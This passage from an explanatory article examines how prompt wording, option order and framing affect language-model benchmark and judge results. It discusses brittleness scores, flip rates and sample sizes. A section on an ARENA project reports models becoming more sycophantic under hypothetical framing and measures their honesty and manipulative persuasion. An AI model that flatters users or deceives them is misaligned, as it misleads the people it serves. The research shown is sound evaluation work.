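| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% | 37% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% | 65% |

The Gemma models lose more percentage points of accuracy as they get larger. As a share of accuracy above guessing, their losses hardly differ, while the Qwen models' losses shrink between 4B and 30B and then level off. The largest models look worst when measured by the growth in errors. The loss as a share of accuracy above guessing seems the fairest of these measures for judging whether a model retains its knowledge, and by that measure size helped a little or made no difference. In the Llama family, that share fell from 21% at 3B to 17% at 70B, but the 70B model had also written the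 synonyms, which may have given it an advantage.

Prompt layout can affect models' answers for reasons that have little to do with model size. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. They used 48 layouts, combining four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three separators between options, and they rotated the options to average out order effects. On V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, they compared two sizes of model from each of three families.

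| Model | Accuracy with worst layout | Accuracy with best layout | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 |

The larger model was less sensitive in one family, more sensitive in another and equally sensitive in the third. The smaller Gemma model answered fewer questions correctly, so its accuracy had less room to fall, and its narrow gap is weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute part of this sensitivity to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter is not a separate token, and accuracy often fell with such layouts. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate,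 and the model's accuracy varied least among the seven in the main study. Models in a family often share a tokenizer, in which case adding parameters would not remove this cause of sensitivity.

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones, but their figures could also suggest that more capable models are somewhat less sensitive. For each model, they took the largest loss of accuracy in each of four groups of prompt changes and averaged the four. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least on this measure, 2.6 points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, about 11.5. Losses did not fall steadily with size, as Qwen3-32B lost 3.6 points, Qwen3-8B 6.6 and the smaller Qwen3-4B 4.6. Adding a persona to the prompt lowered accuracy by 14.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.3 for Llama-3.1-70B and only 1.0 for the later Llama-3.3-70B. The last two are the same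 size, so the difference presumably comes from training.

Older results were also inconsistent. Sadrieh describes a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points for the 7B version of Llama-2-chat to 15.6 for the 70B version, while average performance improved. Those models are several generations old, so the result is now mainly a warning against assuming that scale alone removes prompt sensitivity.

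The best evidence over time concerns agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each task five times, then divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. The newest models were generally only modestly better than older ones. Models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but many still lost accuracy on rephrased requests.

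That ratio uses only overall accuracy, so it misses changes that cancel out. One of the two benchmarks, a customer-service simulation called τ-bench, had only 26 usable tasks, so each was worth nearly four percentage points. On the other benchmark, GAIA, the team found no systematic relation between robustness and task difficulty. This seems to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, but their measure counts every change of output, including those that cancel out in overall accuracy.

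### Tests of honesty and flattery

Nearly all these studies measure right and wrong answers. In July 2026, a team in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported a five-day project on whether prompt wording affects tests of a model's behaviour. The team tested 14 models with widely varying scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general ranking of model ability. The three tests measured whether a model is honest, tries to persuade people of things it shouldn't, or is sycophantic (flatters or agrees with the user too readily). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, from typos to changes of tone. The team ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and LLM judges scored the replies.

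The team had predicted that more capable models would be less affected, but found no general trend in either direction. The one exception was that presenting the situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. The team points out that a few weak Llama models accounted for most of this relation with capability.

The project is too small to rule out a trend. It used two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so its results might depend on those seven situations. Running each variation four times also gives a very rough estimate. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error from four replies is 25 percentage points. With 26 variations and three tests, there are 78 possible effects, and about four would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. The finding about hypothetical framing therefore needs repeating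 on new prompts. A hypothetical is also arguably a different request, so a somewhat different reply could be reasonable.

Many of the scores were also close to 0 or 1. A model that is honest in all 20 baseline runs cannot score higher for honesty, and a variation that makes it slightly more likely to lie may not change any of four replies. The same happens in knowledge tests when models get nearly everything right.

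### Fewer unstable answers, higher brittleness score

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that differences no longer show. It also distorts comparisons between weak and strong models. Suppose two models each have some items they always get right, some they always get wrong, and some on which each version of the prompt has an even chance of producing a right answer.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
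|---|---|---|
| Items always right | 50% | 92% |
| Items always wrong | 30% | 2% |
| Unstable items, right half the time | 20% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Average variance within items | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Total variance | 0.240 | 0.0475 |
| Brittleness score | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Flip rate between two versions | 10% | 3% |
| Share of errors that fall on unstable items | 25% | 60% |

The strong model has 70% fewer unstable items than the weak one and a flip rate less than a third as high, but its brittleness score is about 50% higher. The score is the variance within items divided by the total variance. Each unstable item contributes 0.25 to the variance within items, which is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the weak model and 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015 for the strong one. The total variance, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), falls by a larger proportion, from 0.24 to 0.0475, so the score rises from 0.21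 to 0.32.

Both measures are valid. If a model's errors were scattered at random over the items, two versions would disagree on 48% of items for the weak model and 9.5% for the strong one. The brittleness score is the actual flip rate divided by that figure, which gives 10/48 (0.21) for the weak model and 3/9.5 (0.32) for the strong one. The strong model's higher score means that wording accounts for a larger part of its remaining errors. The flip rate measures how often a rewording changes the result, and it has fallen from 10% of items to 3%.

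A flip rate can count only changes in correctness, as here, or any change of answer. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counted any change. Under one kind of alteration, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8, because Qwen more often changed one wrong answer to another. Such changes become rarer as accuracy rises, because the model has fewer wrong answers to begin with. Part of any fall in the flip rate may therefore reflect only fewer mistakes. Size alone also predicted little in this study. Depending on the task, the same kind of alteration changed between 5% and 11% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers and between 15% and 38% of those of Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size.

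### The number of items needed

High accuracy also makes it harder to tell whether a particular rewording does any harm. When an evaluator compares two versions of a prompt item by item, only the items whose correctness changes carry information. The number of items needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × *d* / δ²

where *d* is the share of items whose correctness differs between the versions and δ is the change in accuracy that the evaluator wants to detect. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

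Suppose a rewording lowers each of the two models' accuracy on its unstable items from 50% to 40%. For the weak model, overall accuracy falls by two points and 10% of items are scored differently between the versions, so the evaluator needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 items. For the strong model, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points and 3% of items are scored differently, so the evaluator needs 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.006², or about 6,500. Detecting the same effect on unstable items therefore takes a test more than three times as long for the strong model.

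MMLU, with 15,908 questions, is large enough for this, but GPQA, with 448, is too small. On GPQA, the evaluator could reliably detect a fall in the strong model's accuracy only if it were about 2.3 points or more, which means the model would have to lose 38% of its unstable items. A report that a rewording had "no significant effect" on a model with 95% accuracy may therefore mean very little unless it also gives the smallest effect the test could have detected.

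### What the scores on MMLU and GPQA mean

Romanou and colleagues also calculated a brittleness score for each of their six multiple-choice benchmarks, combining the results of all the models. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from differences between versions of the prompt for the same item. On the other four (TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC), most of it came from differences between items. They interpret the MMLU and GPQA result as a sign of saturation, in which many models know about equally much of what the benchmarks test and now differ mainly in how well they cope with altered prompts.

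The arithmetic above shows how saturation can raise the score, and this explanation fits MMLU reasonably well. It fits GPQA badly, at least for the open models, because their scores are far from the ceiling. In the tests by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, the nine models averaged 45% on GPQA, and Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models behind the Brittlebench figures, got only 46%.

Guessing could produce the same result. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and guesses the rest at random each time the prompt changes. Each guessed item has a 25% chance of being right and contributes 0.25 × 0.75 to the variance within items. The brittleness score is then 0.25 divided by the model's accuracy, which gives 0.54 at 46% accuracy, without any saturation, and 0.28 at 90%. The score therefore falls as accuracy rises for a model that guesses this way, but it went up for the two models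 in the table. Real models tend to favour certain letters or positions when they guess, which would lower the score somewhat.

A high benchmark-level score therefore has at least two explanations, which call for different responses. If models nearly always know the answer but occasionally get it wrong because of the wording, the benchmark has become a test of robustness. If they are guessing, the benchmark is still hard, and rewording only changes which guesses are right. An evaluator can distinguish the two from each unstable item's success rate across versions. Rates of around 90% suggest occasional slips, and rates of around 25% suggest guessing.

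### Remedies and their biases

Harder tests can reveal differences that near-perfect scores hide, because models make more errors on them. But models also guess more on harder questions, and the results show how wording affects questions at the edge of a model's ability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues object that robustness research already concentrates on hard tasks and overlooks those that models have mastered, which people can most safely delegate to them. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails learns little from how much wording affects the model's answers to graduate-level physics questions.

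*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses elementary tasks that people solve easily, groups them into families of four related prompts, and gives credit only when the model passes all four. This spreads out scores near the top without making the questions harder. If failures are independent, a model that passes each prompt 99% of the time would pass about 96% of the families, while one that passes 95% of the time would pass about 81%. Chance failures also lower the score, as with any measure that requires success on every version.

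Faulty items matter more as scores rise, whether the test is easy or hard. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. In the invented example, the 2% of items that the strong model always gets wrong might have wrong answers in the key. Removing them would raise the brittleness score from 0.32 to 0.52. Near the ceiling, the brittleness score depends heavily on a few items, which someone should check by hand.

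Another approach is to find the unstable items in a pilot run and test only those. Each later experiment then needs far fewer items. If every item were a coin toss, 392 would be enough to detect the rewording in the example above, for either model. But to find 392 such items for the strong model, the evaluator would first have to screen about 6,500, so this approach reduces the total amount of testing only when the same set is used for many rewordings.

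Selecting items whose answers changed in a pilot can also inflate the measured flip rate. If a model answers each of 1,000 items correctly 95% of the time regardless of wording, two runs will disagree on about 95 of them by chance. If the evaluator keeps only those 95 and counts the pilot answers as data, the flip rate will appear to be 100%, while fresh runs on the same items would give about 9.5%. The evaluator therefore has to discard the pilot answers after using them to choose the items.

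Choosing items with one model also biases the comparison against that model. For example, two models might each be unstable on 60 items out of 1,000, but on different ones. On items chosen because the first model's answers changed, the first would have a flip rate of 50%, while the second would seem almost perfectly steady, even though it is equally unstable overall. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing items with a separate group of models that they don't intend to compare. They can also include a random sample of the stable items and give each a larger weight to estimate the flip rate for the whole test.

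Selection is harder to notice when an evaluator takes only the items a model got right with the original prompt and reports how many it gets wrong with a second version. The model got some of those items right by luck, and unstable items that went from wrong to right aren't counted. In the example, the weak model would therefore lose about 8% of its correct answers and the strong one about 1.6%, even if the second version were no harder than the first. Running the original prompt twice and applying the same rule shows how much of the loss would have happened without changing the prompt.

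Reporting both an absolute and a relative measure avoids having to choose a subset, and both can be calculated from the same results. The flip rate describes what users will experience, and the brittleness score describes how far a model's remaining errors depend on wording. Both need to be reported with accuracy, because a model with 95% accuracy on each of two versions cannot have a correctness flip rate above 10%, even if it never misses the same item on both. A rate of 9% would therefore be alarming for that model but unremarkable for one with 60% accuracy.

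## The order of options, examples and premises

Reordering the answer options is the cleanest test of prompt sensitivity, because the question and the set of options stay the same. Evaluators don't have to judge whether a synonym removed a clue, as they do when a question is reworded. Any systematic shift in a model's choices as the options move is bias. The evaluator only has to leave out items whose options refer to each other, such as "Both A and B".

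If a model knows the answers to 70% of the items on a four-option test and picks the first option on all the others, its score depends on how many of those others have the correct option first.

| Position of the correct options | Score |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the four positions | 70 + 30 × ¼ = 77.5% |
| Always first | 70 + 30 = 100% |
| Never first | 70% |

Real answer keys are less extreme but can still be uneven. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that language models rarely put the correct answer at D when they write multiple-choice questions. Any model that avoids D when it guesses would get an inflated score on a test made of such questions.

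### Position and label

The first option is usually labelled "A", so a model that favours it may prefer either the position or the letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed how large the combined effect could be by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when that letter was A and fell to 41.2% when it was D. GPT-3.5-turbo normally scored 14 points more than LLaMA-30B, but three points less when every correct answer was at A.

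The team then tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo's bias came from the options' letters or their positions. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy over the four letters that could hold the correct answer, which was normally 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A and C from top to bottom, only reduced it to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking the model to write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for certain letters was a main cause of the bias, and that preferences for positions existed but were irregular.

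The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the bias. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) judged the shuffling experiment inconclusive because its effect varied widely between models. In the same paper, replacing the letters with rare symbols changed the bias unpredictably. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, they also changed how they scored the open models, using the likelihood of each option's text. Evaluators who only want a fair score don't need to know what causes the bias, because moving the options under fixed letters balances preferences for both letters and positions.

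### What the permutation methods cost and estimate

Four options have 24 possible orders, so full permutation, which tests every order, takes 24 runs per item. With ten options it would take over 3.6 million. Cyclic permutation uses only the rotations ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, which put every option in every position once. Most options keep the same neighbours in each rotation, so this method can miss changes in the model's answers that occur with other orders.

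| Method | Runs per item | Result for the model above | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, balanced key | 1 | 77.5% | Average accuracy, including lucky guesses |
| Average over rotations | 4 | 77.5% | The same, whatever the key |
| Average over all orders | 24 | 77.5% | The same, including effects of neighbouring options |
| Right in every rotation | 4 | 70% | Accuracy that does not depend on position |
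| Chi-square test on chosen positions | 1, with a balanced key | First position chosen 47.5% of the time, the others 17.5% each | Whether the model favours a position |

Averaging over answer positions changes an overall score little if the answer key is already balanced across those positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D. But the original single run, which had a roughly balanced key, gave almost the same scores as the average of the four runs.

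Counting an item only if the model gets it right in every order removes nearly all the credit for guessing. But a chance slip in any one order loses the item, as with any measure that requires success on every version. If the model in the example slipped at random on 2% of the items it knows in each order, its score would fall from 70% to 64.6%.

A chi-square test compares the number of times the model chose each position with the number expected if it had no preference. On 400 items with a balanced key, the expected number is 100 per position. The model in the example picks the first option 190 times and each of the others 70 times, which gives 90²/100 + 3 × 30²/100 = 108, far above the 5% significance threshold of 7.8. The test needs a balanced key or shuffled options, because a perfect model would also choose the first position every time if the correct answer were always there. *Typedbench*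 (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) runs each item in three random orders before applying the test. Runs of the same item are not independent, so counting them as separate observations overstates the evidence.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how a preference for positions relates to the number of changed answers. Under rotation, an item whose answer never changes adds one choice to each position, so only items whose answer changes at least once can make the totals uneven. If the flip rate is the share of such items, then

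spread of choices over positions = flip rate × spread of choices among the items that flipped

where each spread is a standard deviation. The model in the example flips on 30% of items and always picks the first position on them, which gives 0.30 × 0.433 = 0.13. A model that flipped on 60% of items and picked the first position on them 62.5% of the time, with the rest spread evenly, would also have a spread of 0.60 × 0.217 = 0.13. Twice as many of its answers would depend on order, but a single bias score would not reveal it.

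The two factors also respond to different remedies. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on benchmarks with more than two options and found that accuracy varied by an average range of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct answer. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter reduced the range to 9.6 points but left the flip rate unchanged. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse reduced the range to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. This second method also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of items with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added stability was in wrong answers.

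Rotating the options corrects only for their order. Rosenthal and colleagues rotated the options in questions about images, but changing the label style and punctuation still moved one model, LLaVA-OV, from sixth to first of seven. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the answer options from legal questions, and points out that reordering does not help when the correct option is recognisable from its content alone. In Parupudi's comparison, the choice of scoring method affected more results than option order did.

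### Frontier models on exam questions

Option order hardly affects recent frontier models on standard exams. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, before and after shuffling each question's five options. GPT-5's answers changed between right and wrong on five questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on seven and Claude Opus 4's on 11. The answers of two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed this way on 308 and 259 questions (30% and 25%).

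About as many of the small models' answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Ku therefore attributes the changes to randomness rather than position, but a preference for one position can produce the same symmetry. The model in the worked example picks the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer, and a shuffle moves the correct option into first place about as often as it moves it out. Ku's other test is better evidence, as none of the eight models chose some letters significantly more often than others.

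Ok and colleagues examined the role of chance by giving three commercial models MMLU questions in four rotations and repeating one rotation.

| Model | Answers differ between two runs of the same order | Answers differ between two orders | Answer changes at least once over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

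Most of GPT-6 Luna's 34.2% disagreement between two runs is due to chance, and reordering adds only about four percentage points. Without the repeated run, the full 34.2% would look like severe order sensitivity. For the other two models, the effect of order is indistinguishable from zero.

### Judges comparing two answers

Order effects are still large when a model has to choose the better of two texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders and allowed no ties. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, on 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on replies containing advertisements and found that swapping the order of the replies produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of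 the time on average.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges and measured how far the win rate of the reply shown first departed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but had biases above ten points, so rerunning a judge with the replies in the same order will not reveal the bias. Order may still affect a judge with a low figure, because a preference for the first reply on some pairs can cancel out a preference for the second on others.

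A judge's bias can also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split by only 4.1 points in that study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, it judged 908 pairs inconsistently, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of judgment. Each model compared two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that were nearly identical, except that the team had added a methodological flaw to one. The models saw each pair in both orders. Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in about 66% of presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It was therefore right in exactly one order for 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs. The newer Opus 5 and Fable 5 were right in 86% to 88% of presentations and in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, so their choice changed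 with the order for about one pair in six.

Some of those conflicts are probably due to chance, since the team ran each order only once. If Opus 4.6's two verdicts on a pair were independent, it would be right both times on 0.66² = 44% of pairs, which is almost exactly the observed figure. But when models were right in only one order, it was often the one with the sound proposal first, and chance alone would not produce that pattern. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually recognise the problem but did not do so reliably in both orders. The team had also removed pairs that a group of models solved in both orders, so the rates describe difficult comparisons.

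Difficulty probably explains much of the contrast between exams and judging. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that order affected judges' verdicts mostly when the two texts were close in quality. Ok and colleagues found that exam answers flipped mostly when a model gave its top two options similar probabilities. Frontier models rarely do this on MMLU, but a judge often has to choose between two good replies. Evaluators can run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, though this doubles the number of model calls.

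### Orders that can carry meaning

A good reasoner should sometimes respond to the order of other parts of a prompt. If few-shot examples are separate illustrations of one rule, their order carries no information. The large swings in accuracy that Lu and colleagues found when reordering such examples for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were therefore a fault, though current models may not share it. But if the examples are customer complaints in date order and the company changed its refund policy halfway through, the later examples should count for more, and a model that ignored the order would be under-sensitive.

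Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders and 16 in about 21 trillion, so evaluators usually have to sample a few orders at random. The examples can also change which options a model favours. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B avoided option C when given no examples and favoured it when given five. A test of option order should therefore keep the examples fixed.

The order of premises does not affect an argument's validity, but it does influence people, as *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes. Reversing the premises made most of the models tested in that paper less likely to commit certain human-like fallacies. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which performance fell by over 30% when the premises were not in the order the reasoning uses them. One likely reason is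 that a model processes text from left to right and cannot interpret a premise in light of a later one. A chain of thought may help by letting the model restate the premises in a more useful order.

Premise order sometimes affects newer models much less. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles about who is in front of whom. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them as well, for example by turning "Ann is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Ann", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Reshuffling may have changed more individual answers than the 1.4 points suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, when the same study added distractors, GPT-5-mini's average accuracy barely changed, although 14.8% of its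 answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

Order effects also appear on harder logic problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of logical clauses could all be true together, and found that clause order significantly affected performance on every type of problem. On one type, shuffling the clauses improved performance, apparently because placing related clauses side by side had suggested a misleading pattern. There may therefore be no single best order for evaluators to use.

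Premises about events need more care because reordering them can change their meaning. "He took the tablet. He felt sick." suggests that the tablet made him sick, while the reverse order suggests that he took it to feel better. An evaluator can avoid this by stating when each event happened or by using premises that don't describe a sequence.

The order of messages in a conversation often affects the correct answer, so a fair test moves only independent facts and keeps each correction after the statement it corrects. If a user gives a budget of £500 and later changes it to £800, the second figure applies, and reversing the messages should change the recommendation. But a penicillin allergy is an independent fact, and it should rule out the same drugs whether the user mentions it in the first message or the sixth. The test should include positions in the middle of a long conversation, because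 earlier research cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that models make best use of information at the beginning and end of their context.

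## Gain-loss framing and the information a frame carries

In the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, 600 lives are at risk. One group chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Safe programme | Risky programme | Share choosing the safe programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | One-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved, otherwise nobody | 72% |
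| Loss | 400 people will die | One-in-three chance that nobody will die, otherwise all 600 | 22% |

The framing gap is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording, here 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither is better by that measure. To measure the gap in a language model, an evaluator runs each wording many times and compares how often the model chooses the safe option.

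### Whether a gap shows irrationality

Researchers commonly take framing effects as evidence that people's decisions are incoherent, as the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* notes. The argument has three premises:

1. The two wordings describe the same outcomes.
2. They give the reader the same information.
3. Equal information warrants equal choices.

The two versions describe the same outcomes only if people read the numbers as exact. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, just as someone who says they have £10 for a taxi may have £15. The safe programme would then save between 200 and 600 people, which is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400, which leaves at most 200 survivors and makes the gamble at least as good. Someone who read the numbers this way would be right to choose differently in the two versions.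 Writing "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", or stating both how many are saved and how many die in each version, rules this reading out.

*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) questioned whether the two wordings give the same information. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information-equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. They argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only if the frames are equivalent in this sense, which is stricter than logical equivalence. For example, people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two explanations. "Lean" may simply have more pleasant associations, or "75% lean" may imply that beef is typically less lean than this, in which case the shopper is responding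 to evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a frame can reveal. Suppose a doctor describes an operation by its survival rate 80% of the time if she favours it and 40% of the time if she doesn't, and otherwise gives its death rate. A patient who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she favours it should raise that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67% after hearing the survival rate, and lower it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25% after hearing the death rate. If the patient knew that she had tossed a coin to choose the wording, the probability would stay at 50%.

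This kind of leak explains the beef label better than it explains the disease problem. The disease problem describes both programmes in the same wording, so the wording is a less clear sign of which programme the speaker prefers.

The claim that equal information warrants equal choices needs qualifying when the options are equally good, because someone indifferent between the programmes makes no mistake by choosing one today and the other tomorrow. But indifference alone would not make people favour the safe option in one version and the risky option in the other, so a gap of 50 points still needs explaining. The gap also matters in practice, whether or not anyone is irrational, because whoever writes the question partly determines the answer.

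An evaluator can test the leakage explanation directly in a language model by stating in the prompt how the wording was chosen. If the model is drawing inferences about the speaker, its gap should shrink when it is told that a coin toss decided the wording, and grow when it is told that a well-informed adviser did. If the model is reacting to the words "saved" and "die" themselves, the gap should change little.

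### What better models may infer from phrasing

A model that gets better at working out what people mean may also infer more from their phrasing, so its framing gap could grow as it improves. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measurement, though it studied which instructions models follow, not how they choose between gains and losses. The researchers gave five open models 50 pairs of harmless but contradictory requests, such as summarizing the benefits of renewable energy only in bullet points and only in a single paragraph. With no further text, the models tried to satisfy both requests in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then put a short prefix before the second request, such as a statement that it had executive sponsorship, and measured how often the models followed that request alone.

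The average rate over 400 prefixes was 27% for Mistral-7B, 44% for Mistral-24B, 40% for Kimi-K2, and 60% or more for two Qwen models. Nonsense text of similar length also changed the replies, but the meaningful prefixes raised the rate by a further 43% to 233%, depending on the model. Prefixes that presented the request as hypothetical had some of the smallest effects, although hypothetical wording made models more sycophantic in the ARENA project.

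Geng and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B responded least because it is worse at understanding social cues, not because it is more robust. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few models, and Kimi-K2, an otherwise strong model, responded less than Mistral-24B. The study also did not test whether the models' inferences were sound. A claim of authority is a good reason to prioritize a request only if the claim is probably true. The team does not think responding to such cues is necessarily a flaw, since people do it too. Likewise, a larger framing gap in a more capable model could reflect better understanding or a stronger bias, and we cannot tell which from the size of the gap alone.

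### Gambles in which one option pays more

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States, using three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

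Each pair also had a version in which the payoffs were losses. The team varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation it requested, and whether the prompt stated the probabilities or listed past payoffs. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

The leading reasoning models in the study, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like an agent that always maximises the average payoff. Across the questions, their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's, compared with below 0.5 for four conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The order of the options and whether the payoffs were gains or losses barely affected reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of conversational models.

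The average payoffs are unequal in every pair, so a model that multiplies correctly has a reason to prefer the same option whatever the order. In the disease problem the averages are equal, so multiplying gives no reason to prefer either programme. The study therefore shows that reasoning models calculate reliably, but not how they would choose between the two.

The loss versions also differ from those in the disease problem because they change the outcomes, not just the description. Losing 3,500 is not another way of describing winning 3,500. To redescribe the second pair as losses, the prompt would have to give the reader 5,000 and then offer a 20% chance of losing all of it or a certain loss of 1,500. Ge and colleagues instead reversed the sign of every payoff, which also reverses the option with the better average. Their formula allows for this:

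frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the model chose a given option, and the average is over all questions. The next table shows the formula's results for the second pair, where *p* is the share of runs in which the model chose the gamble.

| Chooser | Takes the gamble for gains | Takes the gamble for losses | Frame consistency |
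|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Avoids risk in both versions | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Someone who always takes the certain amount scores zero, the lowest possible score, even though that policy is coherent. Someone who follows the human pattern from the disease problem gets the highest score, as does someone who tosses a coin. This may explain why the study found that framing affected people much less than conversational models. People's choices between losses were close to random when the questions stated the probabilities, and the formula treats random choices as consistent. A model that always picks the option listed first would also score zero, so some of the conversational models' apparent sensitivity to framing could be sensitivity to order. The similarity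 between reasoning models and the payoff maximiser doesn't depend on this formula, so that result is more reliable.

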